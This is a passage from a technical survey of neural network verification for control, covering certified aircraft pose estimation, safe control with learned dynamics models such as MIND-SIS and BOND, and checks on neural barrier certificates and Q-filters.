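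The system estimates the pose of a parked aircraft, meaning its position and rotation relative to the camera. A network first locates 23 keypoints on the aircraft. For each keypoint, it produces a heatmap that scores how likely each pixel is to be that keypoint. A standard geometric algorithm, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), then finds the pose that best matches the keypoints. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) turned a tolerance for pose error into a problem that existing verifiers can handle.

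The input set is the convex hull of a photograph and several altered copies, which have added people or vehicles, or different brightness or contrast. ModelVerification.jl accepts this kind of set.

The basic pose tolerance was 10 degrees about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. Luo and colleagues approximated PnP by a linear function near the correct pose, which turns the tolerance into linear limits on the keypoint errors. These limits apply to all 46 coordinates together, but the available verifiers could only check each keypoint separately. They therefore searched for a large box of errors that fits inside the limits.

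The box excludes some harmless combinations of errors. For example, suppose two errors a and b must satisfy |a + b| ≤ 4. Limiting each error to between −2 and 2 guarantees this, but it also excludes a = 3 and b = −3, which cancel out.

The last step turns each keypoint into a classification problem. The method divides the heatmap into patches, with one patch centred on the true keypoint, and averages the scores in each. If a keypoint may move by one pixel in any direction, the patches are 3×3, and a 12×12 heatmap becomes a choice among 16 classes. The verifier checks that the correct patch always has the highest average. This step replaces the original network's softmax, whose exponentials are hard to bound.

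### What the certificate guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove that the patch check is sound and complete, meaning it agrees exactly with the keypoint limits, if every heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric around it. Heatmaps measured on thousands of images were close to symmetric, but the theorem assumes exact symmetry, including for unsampled images in the hull.

The linear approximation of PnP adds another uncertainty. Luo and colleagues sampled corners of the error box and found that 99.90 percent gave an acceptable pose at the basic tolerance. Dividing the joint limits by 1.5 raised this to 99.9993 percent, but it cut the share of certified images from 55.3 to 16.7 percent in a test with four altered copies and objects only in the background. A "holds" result is therefore strong evidence about the pose, but not a strict proof.

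A failed check is weak evidence that the pose error is unacceptable, because the method rejects nearly all the errors that the system could tolerate. Only about 3 in 100,000 sampled acceptable pose errors produced keypoint errors inside the box.

Luo and colleagues tested two networks on 200 photographs. The smaller had about 657,000 parameters and took 64×64 images. At the basic tolerance with four altered copies, the method certified 55.3 percent of cases when the added objects were in the background and 28.0 percent when they overlapped the aircraft. The mean times were 73 and 109 seconds. With a tolerance 1.5 times as large, the rates rose to 85.5 and 50.4 percent. The rates cover only photographs whose pose estimate was acceptable before any alteration.

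The larger network, based on the ResNet-18 architecture, had about 12 million parameters and took 256×256 images. The alterations were random 3×3 blocks. The method certified 93.5 percent of cases with blocks in the background and 94.0 percent with blocks over keypoints, but the keypoint cases took 26 minutes on average. That is a substantial network to verify, though the alterations were small and the test used the larger pose tolerance, 15 degrees and up to 30 metres.

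### Checking the keypoints together

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removed the box and checked the joint limits directly. ModelVerification.jl first computes an over-approximation of all the heatmaps the network can produce. A mixed integer program then searches that set for heatmaps whose peaks, taken together, break the joint limits. In the small example, this method would accept a = 3 and b = −3 and reject a = 3 and b = 2.

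If the program has no solution, the keypoints are guaranteed to stay within the joint limits. If it has one, the result is "unknown", because the over-approximation may include heatmaps that the network cannot produce. The method uses the heatmap peaks directly, so it no longer needs the symmetry assumption.

The gain was large, as the table shows for the smaller network with four altered copies and objects only in the background. It gives the share of cases certified, except in the testing column, which gives the share in which all 100 random images from the hull passed.

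| Pose tolerance | Testing | Joint check | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100.0% | 97.0% | 53.0% |
| Half | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| One fifth | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| One tenth | 90.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

When the objects overlapped the aircraft, the joint check certified 51.6 percent of cases at the basic tolerance, compared with 31.0 percent for separate checks. At one tenth of the tolerance, it certified only one case in 53. Luo and Liu attribute the remaining gap to loose bounds on the heatmaps. Some of the gap could come from real failures that 100 random images did not reveal.

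The program starts with about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel of the 23 heatmaps. Many pixels can never be the peak, because their highest possible score is below another pixel's lowest. Removing them left an average of about 53 variables for background objects at the basic tolerance, and about 820 for overlapping ones. The joint check took an average of 36 seconds in the background case and 231 seconds in the overlapping case, compared with 21.5 and 66 seconds for separate checks. The joint check was faster for background objects at the strictest tolerance, but mainly because the solver quickly found possible violations and returned "unknown".

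The soundness theorem covers the keypoints, but the step from keypoints to pose still uses the linear approximation of PnP. The joint limits allow larger individual errors than the box did, and the approximation becomes less accurate as errors grow. The 99.90 percent measured at the corners of the box therefore does not apply to the joint check.

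## Safe control with learned neural network models of motion

A robot can be within its safety limits and still have no way of staying within them. Suppose a vehicle drives straight towards an obstacle at speed 2, can brake at a rate of at most 4, and must stay at least 1 unit away. It needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 units to stop. At a distance of 1.3 it still obeys the rule, but even with full braking it will stop 0.8 units from the obstacle, which is too close.

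These speed and braking limits come from a simulated vehicle in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021). A neural network dynamic model (NNDM) is a network f that predicts how a system's state x changes under a control input u:

x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, u_k)dt,

where k counts the time steps and dt is the length of one step. Engineers train such models when the equations of motion are too hard to write down. But a network's weights don't reveal a stopping distance, so it is hard to tell which states are doomed.

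### Safety indices and control invariant sets

A safety index φ is a function of the state that is zero or below where the system counts as safe. The rule above gives the index φ₀ = 1 − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle. At every step, Wei and Liu require a control that satisfies

φ(x_{k+1}) ≤ max{0, φ(x_k) − γdt},

where γ is a positive constant. If the state is safe, the right-hand side is 0, so the next state must be safe too. If the state is unsafe, φ must fall by at least γdt per step until it reaches zero. With γdt = 0.1, a system that starts at φ = 0.35 is safe again within four steps.

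The condition helps only if some allowed control can meet it. At d = 1.3 and speed 2, φ₀ is −0.3, which gives no warning, and a moment later even full braking violates the condition. The controller therefore needs persistent feasibility, meaning that some allowed control meets the condition at every future step. This requires keeping the system in a control invariant set, a set of states from which some allowed control always keeps the system in it.

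For the vehicle, an index that includes the speed v, such as φ = 1 − d + αv, can define such a set. With α = 0.25, a vehicle at speed 2 counts as safe when d is at least 1.5, which leaves just enough room to brake. But under full braking φ changes at the rate v − 4α, which is +1 at that speed, so φ rises above zero whatever the controller does. With α = 0.5, the rate is v − 2, which is never positive at speeds up to 2, so braking keeps φ from rising. However, the vehicle must then stay 2 units away at full speed, although 1.5 would be enough.

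### MIND-SIS: tuning the index, then solving for the control

Wei and Liu's method, MIND-SIS, automates this tuning for an NNDM. For collision avoidance, the index has the form

φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂ḋ + β,

where d_min is the required clearance and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes. An evolutionary search draws many candidate values of α₁, α₂ and β from a bell-shaped distribution. It scores each candidate by the share of sampled states that have no safe control, then moves the distribution towards the best candidates. The search runs offline and aims for a share of zero. Wei and Liu sampled 40,000 states around an obstacle, and the learned index left none of them without a safe control.

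Online, the controller chooses the control that brings the next state closest to a reference trajectory while satisfying the safety condition. To find this control, Wei and Liu encode the neural network dynamics model in a mixed-integer program. They use the exact ReLU encoding that verifiers use, but solve for the best control instead of a counterexample.

They tested the online part on 500 random reference waypoints for each of three networks, with no safety constraint. The average tracking error was below 10⁻⁸, and a step took 0.36 to 1.24 seconds. Picking the best of 100,000 random controls gave an error of 0.012 and took 2.1 to 10.1 seconds. Ipopt, a standard nonlinear solver, took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds but had an error of about 1.9 because it got stuck at poor solutions.

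The safety tests used 100 random tasks of each kind. In safe following, the vehicle must keep its distance from a target between a lower and an upper limit. A task counted as a success if the vehicle never broke the original rule and always had a control that met the condition.

| Safety index | Collision avoidance | Safe following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 43% |
| Hand-tuned | 89% | 82% |
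| Learned | 100% | 100% |

Wei and Liu chose starting states from which the original index would fail, so the 0 percent looks worse than it is. The hand-tuned index, which ignored the control limits, caused no collisions either. In its 11 failures, the vehicle reached a state where no control met the condition. The learned index therefore improved feasibility in these tests but could not lower the collision rate, which was already zero.

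### BOND: a faster but looser model

The MIP becomes slow as the network grows. In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) replaced its integer variables with a polynomial upper bound on each ReLU, a method they call BOND. With a polynomial of degree 1, the bound is the sloping edge of the triangle relaxation. Degree 2 gives a curve that lies closer to the ReLU. For a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the curve is (z + 1)²/4. At z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, the upper bound is 0.25 with the curve and 0.5 with the straight line.

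The table gives the mean time per step for collision avoidance, using a linear measure of tracking error and networks with 100 neurons per layer.

| Network | MIP (seconds) | BOND, degree 1 | BOND, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.058 | 0.0031 | 0.030 |
| 3 layers | 0.255 | 0.0080 | 0.716 |
| 4 layers | 151 | 0.028 | 2.76 |

On the 4-layer network, the degree-1 version cut the time from 2.5 minutes to about 0.028 seconds, which is fast enough to control a moving robot. The degree-2 version was slower than the MIP on the 3-layer network because its curved constraints make the optimisation problem non-convex.

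The relaxed model is faster but less accurate. It allows a range of next states for each control, so the optimiser can plan for a state that the network would not produce. On the 4-layer network, the mean gap between the planned state and the state the network produced was 0.091 for degree 1 and 0.076 for degree 2, compared with about 10⁻⁹ for the MIP.

This gap can cause a crash. When Hu, Lan and Liu combined BOND with an ordinary learned index, the vehicle hit the obstacle. They therefore tuned a more cautious index, which requires the worst next state in the range to satisfy the safety condition. With this index, the vehicle avoided the obstacle. Tuning it took 19.4 hours offline, compared with 4.57 hours for the ordinary one.

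### From sampled states to whole regions

MIND-SIS and BOND both come with feasibility theorems, but zero failures among the sampled states is not enough to apply them. The samples must lie within a distance δ of every state of interest, and each sample must satisfy the condition with a margin to spare. For MIND-SIS, the margin is

ε = k_φ(1 + k_f dt)δ,

where k_φ and k_f limit how fast the index and the network can change. Wider spacing therefore requires a larger margin. In the collision-avoidance case, Wei and Liu also checked the learned index against a separate design rule that guarantees feasibility, which makes this result stronger than the sampling alone.

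The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the vehicle's four variables, 40,000 samples amount to about 14 values per variable. Sampling a robot's ten variables at the same spacing would take about 290 billion samples.

BOND has another weakness in its online step. The controller needs an upper bound on the safety index over all the next states that the relaxation allows, but Hu, Lan and Liu estimated this bound by sampling. If the samples miss the worst state, the estimate is too low and the controller may accept an unsafe control. The theory is sound, but its guarantee therefore does not fully apply to the program they tested.

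In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) check whole boxes of states instead of sampling. Their algorithm starts with boxes that fill the safe region. It keeps a box only if a single control takes every state in it to a state inside the remaining boxes. It splits any box that fails, down to a minimum size, and discards the pieces that still fail. Every state left after k rounds can stay safe for k steps. When a round removes nothing, the remaining boxes form a control invariant set.

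They tested this on a car that had to stay in its lane at 6 metres per second, with steering limited to 5 degrees. The NNDM had two state variables and hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons. On a grid of 1,024 boxes, the algorithm finished after 27 rounds. It called the solver 5,478 times, averaging 0.0765 seconds per call, or about seven minutes in total. A controller that planned five steps ahead then took 0.0074 seconds per step and kept the car inside the set.

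This guarantee covers every state in the set, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The grid had 32 intervals per variable, so four variables would need about a million boxes and ten about 10¹⁵. The network was also much smaller than the 400-neuron model in the BOND tests.

In all three studies, the simulated vehicle moved exactly as the NNDM predicted. This tests the control method fairly but leaves out the model's error. If the network predicts a maximum braking rate of 4 and the real vehicle manages only 3, stopping from speed 2 takes 0.67 units instead of 0.5. The real vehicle would then crash from some states proven safe for the network. Wei and Liu; Hu, Lan and Liu; and Li and colleagues all leave this mismatch to future work.

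### Proving that a learned barrier function is valid

The safety index can be a neural network, which can describe more complicated safe sets than a formula with three parameters. Control engineers call such a network a neural control barrier function. Researchers who verify these functions usually describe the motion with equations, and the network they verify is the safety index.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, check the boundary of the safe set, where φ = 0. At every state there, some allowed control must give

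∇φ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ 0.

Here f and g are known functions that describe the motion, and ∇φ lists the slopes of φ in each direction of the state space. The left-hand side is the rate at which φ changes, so when the condition holds, some control can stop the system from crossing the boundary.

Their method covers the boundary with small boxes and bounds the rate over each one. Earlier methods bounded the slopes and the motion separately and multiplied the intervals, which ignores that both depend on the same state. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for x(1 − x). But the product can't exceed x or 1 − x, so it is at most 0.5. Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise keep their bounds as linear functions of the state, then pass the resulting problem to an ordinary neural network verifier.

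The method's reported verified rate is 20 percent higher than that of interval-based methods, and its reported total time is shorter. This is useful progress, but the method is incomplete, and verifying only part of the boundary does not prove safety because the system could leave through an unverified part.

### The objection about kinks

The standard theorem behind the boundary condition requires φ to be continuously differentiable, meaning its slope never jumps. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. Hu, Yang and colleagues treat the derivative of ReLU as a step function, equal to 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) list the paper by Hu, Yang and colleagues among those that rely on this assumption, which they say "lacks mathematical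 rigor". They explain in an appendix to the extended version (2025) that choosing a value for the slope at the point where a neuron switches does not remove the jump, so the theorem still does not apply.

For example, let φ(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which is just −x written with two neurons. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and its boundary is x = 0. Suppose the system always moves left at speed 1, so it leaves the safe set as soon as it reaches 0. If the step function equals 0 at the kink, both neurons have slope 0 there, so the calculated rate of change of φ is 0 and the boundary check wrongly passes, even though the true rate is +1.

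A check over a small box around x = 0 would correctly fail, because each neuron's derivative could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the bound on the rate would be 2. Hu, Yang and colleagues use boxes, which makes a false proof of this kind much less likely. Their mathematical argument is therefore missing a step, but the objection does not show that their method has certified an unsafe function. The experiments by Ren and colleagues do not settle whether it has, because they compare the new method only with a 2023 method that does not use the step function.

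The test by Ren and colleagues handles the kinks in a ReLU network exactly. The network divides the state space into regions in which it is linear. The algorithm finds one region that meets the boundary of the safe set, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found all such regions. This requires the boundary to be connected. In each region, the algorithm checks the network's constant slope against the motion at every boundary point, including those on the region's edges. Ren and colleagues prove that the safe set is invariant exactly when all these regions pass.

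The method proved 17 of the 24 certificates in their experiments valid and the other 7 invalid, while the 2023 method verified only five. The seven invalid ones are a good argument for verifying trained certificates. But exact verification can be slow. It took 3.9 seconds for a two-dimensional system with a 32-neuron certificate and 8.6 hours for a six-dimensional system with a certificate of two 12-neuron layers. The test also assumes that the motion is already fixed, for example by a given controller, whereas Hu, Yang and colleagues ask whether any allowed control would work.

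In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) take an approach closer to Hu's. They also compute linear bounds on the network's slopes and split any region where the bounds are too loose. Their method allows a choice of control and works with many activation functions besides ReLU. A network with a smooth activation function such as tanh has no kinks, so the objection doesn't apply. They report verifying larger networks than methods based on general logic solvers can handle. For a new certificate, using a smooth network with this kind of verifier seems the simplest way to avoid the problem. The exact test is more useful for a small ReLU certificate that already exists, especially if it may be invalid.

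### Value functions and Q-filters

Liu's group has also trained certificates with verification in mind from the start. Yujie Yang and colleagues, who proposed the Cersyve competition benchmark, did this in 2025 with value functions. A value function gives the worst safety violation that the system will experience if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the vehicle at distance d and speed v, full braking brings it to d − v²/8, so the value is

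V = 1 − d + v²/8.

At d = 1.3 and speed 2, V is 0.2, which correctly marks the state as doomed. V reaches zero at exactly d = 1.5, so it also avoids the extra caution of the linear index.

For more complicated systems, a neural network has to approximate the value function V, and the approximation may be wrong. Yang and colleagues train the network, then run a verifier on it and train it further on the counterexamples. They obtained verified value functions for all nine control tasks in their test set, Cersyve-9.

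A Q-filter, which Liu's group also made verifiable in 2025, scores a state together with a proposed action. Suppose the vehicle is at d = 1.6 with speed 2. If it brakes now, it stops at 1.1, so the score for braking is −0.1. If it first holds its speed for 0.1 time units, it stops at 0.9 and the score is +0.1. The filter therefore allows braking now and blocks holding speed. The filter needs no model of the motion while the robot runs, but verifying it requires one, because the proof has to relate each state and action to the next state. The group verified such filters on four standard control tasks.
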